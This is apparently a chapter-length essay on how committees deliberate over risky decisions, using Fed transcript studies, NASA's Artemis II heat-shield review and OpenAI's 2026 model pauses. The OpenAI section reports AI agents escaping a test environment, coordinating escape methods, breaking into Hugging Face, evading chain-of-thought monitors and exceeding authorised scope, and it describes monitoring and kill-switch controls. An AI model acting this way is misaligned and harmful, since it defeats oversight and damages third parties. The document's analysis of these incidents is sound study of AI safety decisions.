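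After 1993 newer members gained influence compared with veterans. From one meeting to the next, their influence on the whole committee rose by 0.8% to 5.5%, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. Their influence on Greenspan rose by 1.6% to 12.4%. Hansen and colleagues consider his reaction especially important because the committee rarely if ever adopted a policy that he opposed. They conclude that the discipline effect was at least as strong as the conformity effect, and probably stronger.

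The score measures whether later speakers discussed the same subjects, not whether they agreed. If a newer member warned about unemployment and Greenspan spent the next meeting arguing that she was wrong, her score would rise. It would also rise if she guessed which subject was about to interest him and mentioned it first, so this kind of conformity would look like influence.

The score is also relative, so newer members would appear to gain if veterans became less useful, and a loss of candour that affected everyone equally would not appear. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not show that US monetary policy improved. Showing that would require comparing the committee's interest rates with the best choices it could have made on the information available at the time, and economists disagree about what those choices were.

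The average amount of information in a meeting may also be the wrong thing to measure for a dangerous technology. If a launch review gained 50 well-prepared charts but lost one awkward question about a seal, an influence score could still improve.

### Whether members reasoned less

Gardner and Woolley studied a longer period, 1978 to 2007, and looked for signs that members were giving reasons. They made a dictionary of words and phrases people use when they reason, and counted the sentences that contained at least one. These sentences made up 14.3% of the total before disclosure and 18.6% afterwards.

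The rise began years before publication, at almost exactly the time Greenspan became chairman in August 1987, so it isn't clear evidence that publication improved the debate. After allowing for who was chairman, the state of the economy and other factors, Gardner and Woolley found that publication had no significant effect in either direction. Members used fewer contractions, such as "don't", at first, but this formality mostly wore off. They addressed each other by name as often as before, and speakers changed about as often.

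The three studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different things. If a member read out a carefully reasoned statement supporting Greenspan, Gardner and Woolley would count the reasoning words, Meade and Stasavage would record that the member agreed, and Hansen and colleagues would record which subjects the member chose. Reasoning words may even be more common in prepared statements than in spontaneous objections.

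The two studies also make different comparisons. Gardner and Woolley averaged over all members and whole meetings, so if newer members said more in the economic discussion and less in the policy discussion, the two changes could cancel out. They covered a long period, which makes it easier to separate the effect of publication from that of a chairman, but many other things also changed in that time. Hansen and colleagues can detect a difference between newer and longer-serving members, but they can estimate the effect of publication on the whole committee only through the simple comparison that they themselves distrust.

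The two studies still conflict directly on one point, because Hansen and colleagues found fewer separate statements in the policy discussion, whereas Gardner and Woolley found no change in how often the speaker changed after controlling for other factors. Light editing might explain part of the drop in statements if staff removed short interruptions, but it could not easily explain why newer members' statements fell more than veterans'. The most reasonable reading is that debate continued after the transcripts became public, but newer members became more cautious once the chairman had spoken.

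### Debating first and publishing later

The Fed publishes its transcripts after about five years. The delay protects members from immediate political pressure and keeps markets from reacting to a stray remark, but members still know that people will read what they say. A longer delay should weaken both the conformity effect and the discipline effect, because members would care less about harm to their reputations that is ten years away. None of the three studies tested different delays, so they cannot show whether five years is better than three or eight.

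The Bank of England chose to publish only part of its discussion. In 2014 Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, reviewed its practices. Its nine-member Monetary Policy Committee had come to debate freely on the first day of a meeting and read prepared statements on the second. After the review, the Bank committed in 2015 to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years, but not of the first.

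Hansen and colleagues think this arrangement could keep most of the benefit of publication and avoid most of the harm. Members can test a half-formed idea on the first day without a public transcript, but they still have to present a coherent argument on the second, which should encourage them to study the evidence. This is a sensible reading of the Fed's experience, but neither the Fed's transcripts nor the Bank's can prove it, because outsiders cannot compare the Bank's private debates before and after the change.

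The published part can still be useful. Gorduza, Silva Paranhos and Yotzov (2026), in *Narratives under the microscope*, used an AI language model to analyse 258 statements from 29 of the Bank's meetings between 2015 and 2017. For each statement, the model estimated where the member expected inflation to be relative to its target, and growth relative to its sustainable rate, over the coming year. Members' growth expectations fell sharply after Britain voted to leave the European Union in June 2016, then recovered in 2017 as the economy held up better than feared. Readers can see from the statements that members who voted for lower rates in 2016 were responding to a slowdown that many forecasters also expected. Without the statements, readers might conclude from how the economy turned out that those members had been careless.

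The same record leaves out the debate in which members reached those views. If a member raised a good objection on the first day and colleagues talked her out of it, the transcript of the second day may omit it. Prepared statements can also be persuasive without being right. In the forecasting tournament, people held accountable for their method wrote the more persuasive justifications but made the less accurate forecasts. An organisation that used the Bank's design for a safety decision could preserve more of the debate by publishing the main objections raised in private, without names, and the reasons for rejecting them.

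### Changes at the two banks since 2025

The Bank of England has recently put more individual views on the record, and much sooner. In 2025 it began including each member's own explanation of their vote in the minutes. In April 2026 it replaced its single main forecast with three scenarios. Cyprus Mail's *Bank of England economist critiques new forecasting strategy* (2026) reports that the Bank's chief economist, Huw Pill, complained in June that scenarios encouraged members to focus on their own view at the expense of the committee's collective view.

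Pill was describing almost the opposite of conformity. If he is right, asking members for their individual views can make it harder for them to agree, while helping them to dissent. He was one of two members who had just voted against the majority, so he had reason to be dissatisfied with how the committee made decisions. He blamed the scenarios rather than the published explanations, and nobody has yet separated their effects.

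The Fed has moved towards saying less. Warsh became its chairman in May 2026, and at his first meeting the committee cut its public statement from 341 words to 132 and stopped hinting at future interest rates, according to AP's *Warsh's gamble* (2026). He also set up five task forces, including one on communications, and expected them to report by the end of the year (ABA Banking Journal, *Warsh to launch review of how Fed sets monetary policy*, 2026). These changes affect what markets learn straight after a meeting but do not settle what should happen to the transcripts.

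Mint's *Kevin Warsh wanted a 'good family fight' at the Fed* recalls that after his work for the Bank of England, Warsh lamented that the Fed's discussions had turned into stilted readings of prepared remarks once it agreed to publish transcripts. He also thinks that policymakers who publish a forecast start to favour evidence that confirms it. Tetlock's experiments give that worry some support, since people who had already stated an opinion put their effort into defending it. Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, has publicly criticised the new reticence and said he knows of no theory in which markets work better when officials hide their thinking.

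In October 2026 Warsh announced that one of the eight meetings in 2027, and two in 2028, would deal only with long-term strategy. Members will not vote on interest rates at these meetings, and he does not expect a policy statement. NDTV Profit's *US Fed To Reduce Rate-Setting Meetings From 2027* quotes him calling the schedule "more than some administrative detail" because it affects the quality of deliberation. Members may find it easier to raise doubts when there is no vote, since nobody has to defend a position that day. But when reporters asked what the Fed would disclose about these meetings, Warsh said it was not yet obvious (The Standard, *Fed's Warsh announces changes in how future FOMC meetings will go*, 2026). If members expect a full transcript, newer members may be as careful at these meetings as they are now.

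### Familiar decisions and unfamiliar ones

The FOMC makes the same kind of decision several times a year. Its members receive forecasts from a large staff, know how earlier committees handled similar conditions, and can usually correct a mistake at the next meeting. People who must decide whether to use an unprecedented technology may have none of these advantages. The transcripts are therefore better evidence of how experts talk when they expect to be read than of how people discover a danger nobody has thought of.

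Conformity could be worse in decisions about new technology. On the FOMC, the effect was strongest among newer members, who had little reputation to protect them and had not yet learned how far to trust their own judgment. When a technology is new, even the most senior engineer has no record of judging it correctly. Career-concerns theory suggests that a whole committee might then behave like newcomers and agree with whoever speaks first.

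Better preparation may also help a launch committee less than it helps the FOMC. An FOMC member who works harder can find more data about employment or prices, but a launch committee member can study every available test and still learn nothing about a condition that no test has covered. The committee needs either another test or someone who knows about the missing condition, and keeping a transcript that stays secret for five years doesn't provide either.

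## The open review of the Artemis II heat shield

In January 2026 NASA was preparing to send four astronauts around the Moon in a capsule with a heat shield it admitted was flawed. Nobody had travelled that far from Earth in more than fifty years. Jared Isaacman, NASA's new head, called a meeting to review the evidence for the mission, Artemis II, and invited two reporters and two former astronauts who had doubted the plan. One of the former astronauts, Danny Olivas, left satisfied, but the other, Charles Camarda, complained that NASA was defending a decision it had already made. The crew came home safely in April.

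### How the shield broke in 2022

The capsule, Orion, returns from the Moon at about 25,000 miles per hour, which heats its shield to nearly 5,000°F (2,760°C). The shield is made of 186 blocks of Avcoat, a material meant to char and wear away slowly. The Apollo capsules used the same material packed into a honeycomb of more than 360,000 cells, according to Scientific American's *NASA’s Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*. NASA flew a honeycomb shield on Orion once, in 2014, then switched to blocks because they were easier to make. Wattles reports in CNN's *The Artemis II astronauts are heading home* that the honeycomb had also cracked along its seams during manufacture.

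Artemis I, a flight without a crew, returned in December 2022 with chunks of charred material missing from more than 100 places on its heat shield. NASA's Office of Inspector General called this a significant risk to future crews in *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024), partly because the debris could have made a parachute fail. However, the cabin had stayed at a comfortable temperature, and NASA concluded that astronauts on board would have been safe.

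NASA published its explanation in December 2024. Avcoat gives off gas as it heats, and the gas has to escape through pores in the charred layer. On Artemis I, Orion made a "skip entry", dipping into the upper atmosphere and rising out of it before its final descent. Between the two dips the heating eased, so porous char formed more slowly, but the hot material kept producing gas. Most of the Avcoat was not permeable enough to let the gas out, so pressure built up until the material cracked.

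NASA had tested the skip on the ground before the flight, but at much higher heating rates than in flight. The extra heat quickly formed porous char, which let the gas out, so the test did not reveal the problem. The material's survival under severe heating did not show that it would survive milder heating, though an engineer might reasonably have assumed that it would.

The evidence that trapped gas had cracked the shield was good. Engineers cut about 200 samples from the shield and found that the few permeable areas had not cracked. They also ran 121 tests and reproduced the cracking in a stream of superheated gas. None of the experts Wattles interviewed disputed this explanation, but they disagreed about whether NASA understood the process well enough to put people behind another shield of the same kind.

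### Keeping the shield and changing the path

The explanation was a problem for Artemis II because its shield was already attached to the capsule and was even less permeable. Olivas told Wattles that about 6% of the Artemis I shield had been permeable, while none of the Artemis II shield was. NASA had made that change before Artemis I flew, when nobody there knew that permeability would matter so much. In 2024, NASA decided to keep the shield and change the capsule's return path.

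Descriptions of the new path vary. A Lockheed Martin director told the space journalist Leonard David that it involved the "elimination of a skip". NASA's flight director for re-entry said that Orion would still rise after its first dip, but not as high. In October 2026 NASA described the change as a limit on how far Orion could fly between entering the atmosphere and splashing down, so that the shield would spend less time in the temperature range that had caused the damage. NASA also called the new descent steeper. *Orion Artemis I Entry Performance* gives the distance from entry to splashdown on Artemis I as about 3,180 nautical miles (5,900 km).

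The change gave controllers less choice about where to land, because it shortened the skip. The Inspector General had also warned, before NASA decided, that a new path could make the char loss worse or introduce new kinds of failure.

Spaceflight Now's *NASA confident Artemis 2 heat shield will protect crew during re-entry* reports that replacing the shield would have delayed the mission by 18 months or more. NASA had already moved the launch from November 2024 to September 2025, partly because of the shield, and it postponed the flight again later in 2024. NASA expected to have spent more than $55 billion on the rocket, the capsule and their ground systems by September 2025. China was planning to land astronauts on the Moon by 2030, and American officials had often talked of getting there first. It is hard to tell how much this rivalry affected the choice of shield. SpacePolicyOnline's *Artemis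 II Getting Ready For Splashdown Tomorrow* says NASA kept the shield because it was already built and the agency did not want another delay.

Delay was therefore expensive, though nobody's life depended on flying in 2026. NASA also had a technical argument against replacing the shield. It told CNN that changing how the blocks were made would introduce new uncertainties, and a new shield would not have been tested in flight either. Camarda proposed trying the new path without a crew first. That would have met the objection, but it would have required another rocket and a long wait.

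### What the two former astronauts disagreed about

Olivas and Camarda were both well qualified to judge. Olivas is a materials scientist whom NASA had recruited to review its investigation. Camarda spent two decades as a NASA researcher, specialised in heat shields, and flew on the first shuttle mission after the loss of Columbia.

Olivas called the shield "deviant" and said it was not the one NASA would want to give its astronauts. He expected it to crack again. Chang's *Coming home may be the most dangerous part of Moon mission* explains why Olivas supported flying anyway. NASA's simulations assumed that a block would crack as soon as its interior reached a certain temperature, and that each crack would blow a whole layer off the block. The block would then heat faster at the hole and lose another layer. Even on these assumptions, enough of the shield survived in repeated runs with many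 variations of the re-entry. A further analysis removed an entire block and found that the carbon-fibre and titanium structure underneath would keep the cabin intact.

The physicists who asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air had reasoned similarly, exaggerating the danger wherever they were unsure. Such an argument can work without an exact prediction of how a crack will spread, which was important because Olivas agreed with Camarda that NASA had no physics-based model of the material and thought one was almost impossible to build.

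A worst-case analysis covers only the kinds of damage that engineers include in it. Camarda set out his objections in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (2026). NASA's engineers relied on a computer program, the Crack Indication Tool, that they had calibrated on flat samples 4 to 6 inches across, but the real shield is curved and 16.5 feet wide. According to Camarda, the program predicts when a crack might start but not how it grows, and it ignores vibration, air pressure and cracks caused by moisture absorbed on the launch pad. He concluded that NASA could not call its result conservative.

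Olivas accepted that the program could not predict how cracks would grow. But its results had agreed with laboratory tests and had correctly identified the conditions that caused cracking on Artemis I. This is good evidence about the failure NASA already knew of, but much weaker evidence about a failure nobody had seen.

Experts outside the programme gave high estimates of the danger. Camarda guessed that the chance of losing the crew was 1 in 20, more than three times the rate at which NASA lost shuttles. Ed Pope, who founded a company that makes heat-resistant materials, guessed that the chance of the shield failing was between 1 in 5 and 1 in 50. Neither man had calculated his figure or taken part in NASA's investigation. Steve Scotti, a NASA researcher who had advised the investigators, thought the crew would be safe but still described the risk as moderate.

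### The meeting on 8 January

The meeting at NASA's headquarters in Washington lasted three hours. Isaacman told a television station that he had called it to gauge dissenting opinions. Olivas and Camarda attended, along with the engineers who had investigated the damage, members of an independent review team and senior managers. NASA turned down CNN's request to attend, and the two reporters it invited had to treat much of the discussion as off the record because it involved confidential material.

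The investigators presented their explanation of the damage, their simulations and a test in which they applied a torch to the structure behind the shield. Isaacman said afterwards the meeting had "only reaffirmed" his confidence in NASA's engineers. Olivas said it had settled his remaining doubts, and he texted Reid Wiseman, the mission's commander, to tell him so.

Camarda's account is very different. He writes that Isaacman opened by declaring the decision final, and that NASA did not let him present his case. He had one day to read hundreds of pages of technical documents. He had brought a retired NASA researcher who had built a more complete simulation, but says nobody listened to him. NASA's Engineering and Safety Center, which checks the work of other engineers, did not present its results either.

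He also says that the presenters had not planned to show some of the most troubling evidence, including a picture from a ground test in 2019, three years before Artemis I, in which Avcoat had cracked and shed pieces. Camarda asked them to show it to Isaacman. Amit Kshatriya, NASA's associate administrator, replied that hindsight is 20/20. Kshatriya had a point, since one odd result among many is much easier to interpret after a failure. But such tests are meant to produce odd results, and somebody has to follow them up.

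The other item was a chart of when pieces had come off the Artemis I heat shield. Camarda read it as showing that 40–45% of the medium and large pieces broke away during the first four minutes of heating, before the lull that NASA blamed for most of the damage. If so, he argued, changing the reentry path would do little to prevent the same damage from happening again.

This account comes from one angry participant, who had published a book about NASA's failings the year before. But the two accounts are compatible on his main complaint, because a manager who regards a decision as final can still sincerely want to hear objections and come away more confident. Camarda weakens his complaint about his researcher by conceding that even the better simulation could not predict when pieces would break off, so he was asking NASA to wait for a tool that did not exist yet.

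Observers disagreed about how the meeting had ended. Stahl (2026), in *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?*, wrote that two concerned former astronauts "appeared to accept" the decision afterwards. If Camarda was one of them, Stahl was mistaken, because he kept telling journalists that the flight was a bad idea until the crew was on its way home.

### Nine places instead of 103

Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and splashed down on 10 April. In its first assessment, NASA (2026) reported that the heat shield had lost fewer and smaller pieces than on Artemis I. In August, engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center began cutting samples from the shield and X-raying its interior. In October, NASA published a count of nine spots where pieces had come off, compared with 103 on Artemis I in 2022. The engineers were still taking samples then, so they may yet find cracks that did not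 reach the surface.

The safe return is weak evidence about how dangerous the flight was. Camarda himself had thought that the crew would probably survive. Suppose that before the launch somebody gave equal weight to two views, that the chance of disaster was 1 in 20 and that it was 1 in 1,000. A safe flight has a probability of 0.95 on the first view and 0.999 on the second, so afterwards the probability that the first view is right should be

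0.95 / (0.95 + 0.999) = 0.487

It falls from 50% to just under 49%. About 59 safe flights in a row with the same shield and path would bring it down to 5%.

The count of damaged spots is far more informative, because NASA and Camarda had predicted different results. NASA said the new path would reduce the damage. Camarda said it would do little, and that the less permeable shield was even more likely to shed pieces. If the new path had prevented only the damage that came after the first four minutes, and his percentages held for pieces of every size, more than 40 spots should have appeared. The result counts strongly against his prediction, though his chart may still be accurate, since a steeper path also changes the first few minutes.

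It does not answer his other objection, that NASA could not know how bad the worst case might be. The flight did not test the simulations of lost layers and lost blocks, because such damage never came close to happening. NASA's statement that the reduction proved the new path was effective is also a little too strong for one re-entry.

To avoid outcome bias, the decision has to be judged by what people knew in January. By then NASA had reproduced the failure on the ground and had a plausible argument that the crew would survive even if the shield did worse than before. But nobody had flown the new path, and qualified critics thought the danger was many times greater than any passenger would accept. The decision was defensible, and it would have been just as defensible if the crew had died. Before the landing, Olivas and Camarda both told CNN that a lucky result can be mistaken for good judgment,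 and Camarda feared that a safe flight would persuade NASA that it makes such decisions well.

Before Challenger, NASA used the damage to one seal as the standard for judging the next. It handled the cracked heat shield differently, investigating for two years and fitting Artemis III with more permeable blocks. But Artemis III will stay in low Earth orbit, and the following mission, planned for 2028, is supposed to land people on the Moon. On that schedule, the new blocks will first be exposed to the heat of a return from the Moon on a flight carrying a crew.

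### Opening a deliberation and presenting a decision

The January meeting was the last of several occasions on which people outside the programme looked at the problem.

| Occasion | Who saw the evidence | What was still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Independent review, from April 2024 | A panel appointed by NASA | Shield and path |
| Inspector General's report, May 2024 | Auditors, then the public, who saw photographs and a summary | Shield and path |
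| Meeting of January 2026 | Olivas, Camarda and two reporters | Only whether to launch |

A deliberation is open when people join it early enough to find objections that can still change the result. A decision is only being presented when it is explained to people whose agreement is welcome but not needed. By January 2026 the capsule had been on top of its rocket for almost three months. Isaacman could still have called off the launch, and as a newcomer he had no earlier choice of his own to defend. Kennedy was in much the same position when he inherited the plan to invade Cuba. But if the decision was already final when the meeting began, anyone who objected would have had only three hours to get it overturned.

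The independent review came closer to a real deliberation, although the public saw almost nothing of it. Olivas had recommended a larger panel of outside experts, and NASA put Paul Hill, a former shuttle flight director, in charge of it. Hill told Stahl that he had expected to tell the engineers their plan would never work. Even with the engineers' help, his team took weeks to understand the problem fully, far longer than Camarda's single day.

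Camarda was not on the panel. He writes that NASA had refused his offer to assemble an outside team in June 2023, that Hill's team heard little from dissenters, and that its leader insisted on a unanimous report. One member said at first that he would not fly on Artemis II and later changed his mind. Camarda blames the large amount of one-sided information the member received. Hill would presumably say that the member had learned something. The change of mind alone doesn't show who is right, because people who conform to a group can sincerely come to believe its conclusion.

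The silence of NASA employees is equally hard to interpret. Olivas made himself available to employees who were afraid to object openly, and none came forward. Camarda says employees were too frightened to speak. He points out that Dan Rasky, a heat-shield specialist who called the decision reckless, criticised it on television only after retiring.

The January meeting brought the 2019 test to the attention of the person with the final say, because an outsider knew enough to ask for it. It also reassured Olivas, who was hard to convince and could judge the evidence for himself. The crew benefited too, because Wiseman knew about the flaw and could ask an independent expert about it, whereas Challenger's astronauts had never heard of the damaged seals. The meeting produced no new measurements and did not change the plan. Newspaper readers could learn that Isaacman was confident and that one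 former astronaut agreed with him, but could not check the two men's reasons.

Most of the public record of dissent exists because Camarda wrote down his objections and talked to journalists. According to him, NASA blacked out nearly all of the independent review's final report and marked the documents he read as subject to export controls. Such controls have a legitimate purpose, since the technology that protects a returning capsule can also protect a missile's warhead. But they are a weak justification for withholding the photographs of the damage, which the public did not see until the Inspector General published them 17 months after the landing.

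NASA could have run a better review without disclosing controlled details. In the spring of 2024, it could have cleared Camarda to read the same documents as Hill's panel and asked him for a written objection. It could then have required the panel to answer him before NASA chose a path, while the planned launch was still more than a year away. It could also have published the objection and the answer with the controlled details removed. If Camarda had written that a new path would do little to stop the shield breaking up, engineers could have designed a ground test of that claim two years before the astronauts flew.

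## OpenAI's decisions to pause, release and withhold models in 2026

In the second half of 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, decided several times whether to keep training its most capable AI models, release them or withhold them. Its models caused damage during a test in July, so the company could not assume, as the earlier example of an untested project did, that a test might do no harm beyond taking time. OpenAI published its decisions, criteria and some of its evidence, but not the debates behind them.

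### The July breach and the first pause

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models worked as agents, pursuing a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. Some got out of the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California later alleged that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

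Earlier that month, in a smaller incident, agents had brought down one of the company's internal servers. By OpenAI's account, its security team blocked a known weakness, removed exposed passwords and keys, rebuilt the server and let the tests resume. But the agents' behaviour was a larger problem than the damage to the server. They had been using a message board on the server to swap ways of reaching the internet, and the rebuild wiped the board only incidentally.

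Studying that behaviour first would have delayed the tests. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The messages were on OpenAI's own server, so it could have examined them, although hindsight makes an ambiguous outage look like a warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also found signs that its training might have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour.

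OpenAI learned of the attack a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026), and announced it on 21 July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes its response. The company immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success) on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer. Smaller training runs and tests continued, as Fortune (2026) reported when OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August.

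OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored models used.

OpenAI had paused for a similar reason before. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which appeared the day before the company announced the breach, describes a limited internal trial of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that staff had not thought of and existing tests had missed, so OpenAI suspended access, which gave staff time to write new tests based on those failures.

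### A capability that OpenAI could not rule out

On 7 August OpenAI slowed work on Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the July attack. The company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework, which sets its rules for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) quotes two conditions, either of which puts a model at that level. The first is that the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

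Although the evidence in August was preliminary, OpenAI applied its strictest security requirements to Astra and kept many training runs and tests paused until they met those requirements. In 1986, by contrast, NASA treated inconclusive evidence as a reason to launch.

Waiting delayed the release by "a certain number of weeks", according to a spokesperson quoted by Fortune. A rival, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was already selling a comparable product. In June it had released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

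### Why Anthropic saw no need to pause

Anthropic judged in August that it did not need a pause like OpenAI's. It said its guardrails prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

This could have been correct, because a company with better guardrails may need fewer other precautions for an equally capable model. But Anthropic's models had also been involved in security incidents by then, according to a 10 August report reproduced by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). The claim that the guardrails worked therefore needed evidence that outsiders could compare with OpenAI's.

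Anthropic's position changed within weeks. By 25 September, both companies had reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety (Cotra, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had caused the delay and that smaller research projects would continue (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*, 2026). These later decisions do not prove that the August judgment was wrong, because the models and the evidence had changed.

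### Two rules fixed in advance

A capability threshold helps people who are in a hurry because someone has already defined what counts as dangerous. In August, OpenAI's staff could still argue about whether Astra met the definition, but they had much less room to argue that meeting it did not matter, even with a valuable product waiting.

The definition of the threshold includes words that are open to interpretation, such as "many" and "hardened", and OpenAI decides for itself whether a model meets it. OpenAI can still release a model that reaches the threshold if it has stronger safeguards, and OpenAI also judges whether those are strong enough. A company can also change its own rules. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause in similar circumstances, according to TNW's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*.

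The July attack also shows that a list of dangerous capabilities doesn't protect against risks it leaves out, such as less capable agents working together. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level, so the models that broke into Hugging Face had not crossed that threshold.

The second rule, which OpenAI described in August, applies when something already looks wrong. If OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

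The rule makes stopping the default. Suppose that pausing for a false alarm costs 1 and letting a real breach continue costs 1,000. If p is the chance that the alarm is real, pausing is better whenever

p × 1,000 > 1

which means whenever p is above 1 in 1,000. An alarm that three teams have failed to explain in half an hour will usually be more likely than that to be real. The people on duty do not have to work this out at three in the morning, or defend the cost of stopping to a manager who wants the run finished.

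The rule still depends on an alarm, and would do nothing about activity that OpenAI's system had not detected. OpenAI aimed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of the system detecting suspicious activity, so the activity could continue for about an hour before anyone had to stop it. That would have been a great improvement on July. If false alarms were frequent, the teams could also get used to dismissing alarms quickly, much as NASA came to accept damaged seals after successful flights. To judge the rule, outsiders would need to know how often the teams cleared an alarm and later found that it was real.

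### The September release

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level, but that its safeguards were good enough for release under the Preparedness Framework. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, with tighter limits on access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

Some of the published evidence was encouraging. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that had taken part in the July attack. OpenAI also built a test based on that attack. The test gave models very hard tasks and a chance to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving them. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to break in 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

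A result of zero does not rule out misbehaviour. If Astra had a 3% chance of misbehaving in each test, it would get through 100 tests without an attempt about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A group of 700 agents, each with a 1% chance, would make about seven attempts. The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Cotra writes that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or only taught them to do well on the companies' safety tests.

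OpenAI also published an unfavourable finding about Astra. OpenAI's monitors partly read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there and could sometimes evade the monitors when researchers told it to. OpenAI said it saw this mostly when it deliberately pushed the model to hide, and that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions overall.

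The decision to release was therefore a bet that better behaviour would outweigh poorer visibility, and OpenAI's evidence gave it some support. But the announcement that the safeguards were adequate came two days before the release, and the fuller results came out on release day. Outsiders could judge the decision but, like the guests at NASA's January meeting, had little chance to change it.

### The second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

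Later in September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error during training and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models for the second time in three months, then resumed on 1 October with internet access switched off, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The company announced on 23 October that training and internal use had resumed (KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*).

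The second incident showed that the new barriers still had gaps, but also that the monitoring had improved, since OpenAI says its own system caught the model. OpenAI could not be sure how many similar errors remained, and switching off internet access reduced the need to find them all first. In November, OpenAI introduced a central control that stops a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the control fails, models doing OpenAI's most advanced research cannot run.

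OpenAI also postponed GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters relayed a report that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In a document of 18 November, OpenAI said it had postponed the model to gain more time to meet its safety criteria (*Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas*, Exame, 2026). It had released GPT-6.2 Astra the day before, so the delay left it without a new flagship for perhaps a month or two.

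GPT-6.1 Astra was probably the clearest case of OpenAI giving up a release date for safety, but it is also the case outsiders know least about. OpenAI publishes detailed safety results when it launches a model, and it did not launch this one, so outsiders cannot see how badly it did or how its successor differed. When a company publishes evidence only for the models it releases, the public gets no evidence about the models that worried the company most.

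### Rivals, investors, staff and governments

Rivals pushed OpenAI towards haste, though not all the pressures on it did. According to TNW, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause because it thought the world would be less safe if one company stopped while others raced ahead. Fear of a German bomb had supported a similar argument in the 1940s, but in 2026 the rivals were real and released products every few months. This argument can justify continuing at almost any level of danger, unless the companies can agree to slow down together. By August the leading companies had at least signed a joint letter on "pacing" development, according to Axios.

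Investors may have added to the hurry, but there is little evidence that they did. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most in history, according to UA.News. Amodei announced his six-week delay eleven days later, but the timing does not show whether the sale affected any safety decision. OpenAI did not mention a share offering when it explained its August pause and September release.

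When OpenAI restructured, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its directors would consider only its mission of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity, and not investors' interests, when deciding on safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, considers this the most important concession the two states won. The commitment is harder to enforce than it looks, because a director could sincerely believe that humanity benefits if OpenAI stays ahead of its rivals.

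Some staff wanted more caution. According to Exame, Axios interviewed more than two dozen people in November who knew of the discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Employees said that the newest unreleased models were harder to control in internal tests and that the public might never get some of them. The options under discussion included keeping future models inside the laboratories and stopping the training of more advanced ones. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, publicly proposed limiting the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them.

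Governments also pushed for caution. In August members of Congress were preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill, and a group of state attorneys general demanded more transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Under a voluntary accord with the White House, OpenAI agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. This pressure makes it hard to tell how much of OpenAI's caution was its own idea.

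### The debate that stayed private

OpenAI disclosed when it stopped, what definition it applied and how Astra performed on several tests, but not who wanted to stop for longer, who wanted to release sooner, or what probability anyone gave to a serious attack. Outsiders also cannot tell whether anyone thought 1 September was too early or, if so, whether they had a good argument.

The few accounts of disagreement come from former employees. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with outside investigators of the July attack. According to the newsletter thezvi, the stated reason was that they had in some way shared information improperly while working with outsiders. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said none of his colleagues had a good answer when he asked why the company was bargaining with outside auditors over small improvements in access after its chief executive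 had promised much more.

Balesni has a grievance, and OpenAI may have had good grounds for the dismissals. Even so, an employee who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs over contact with outsiders may tell the next auditor less than the rules allow.

### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

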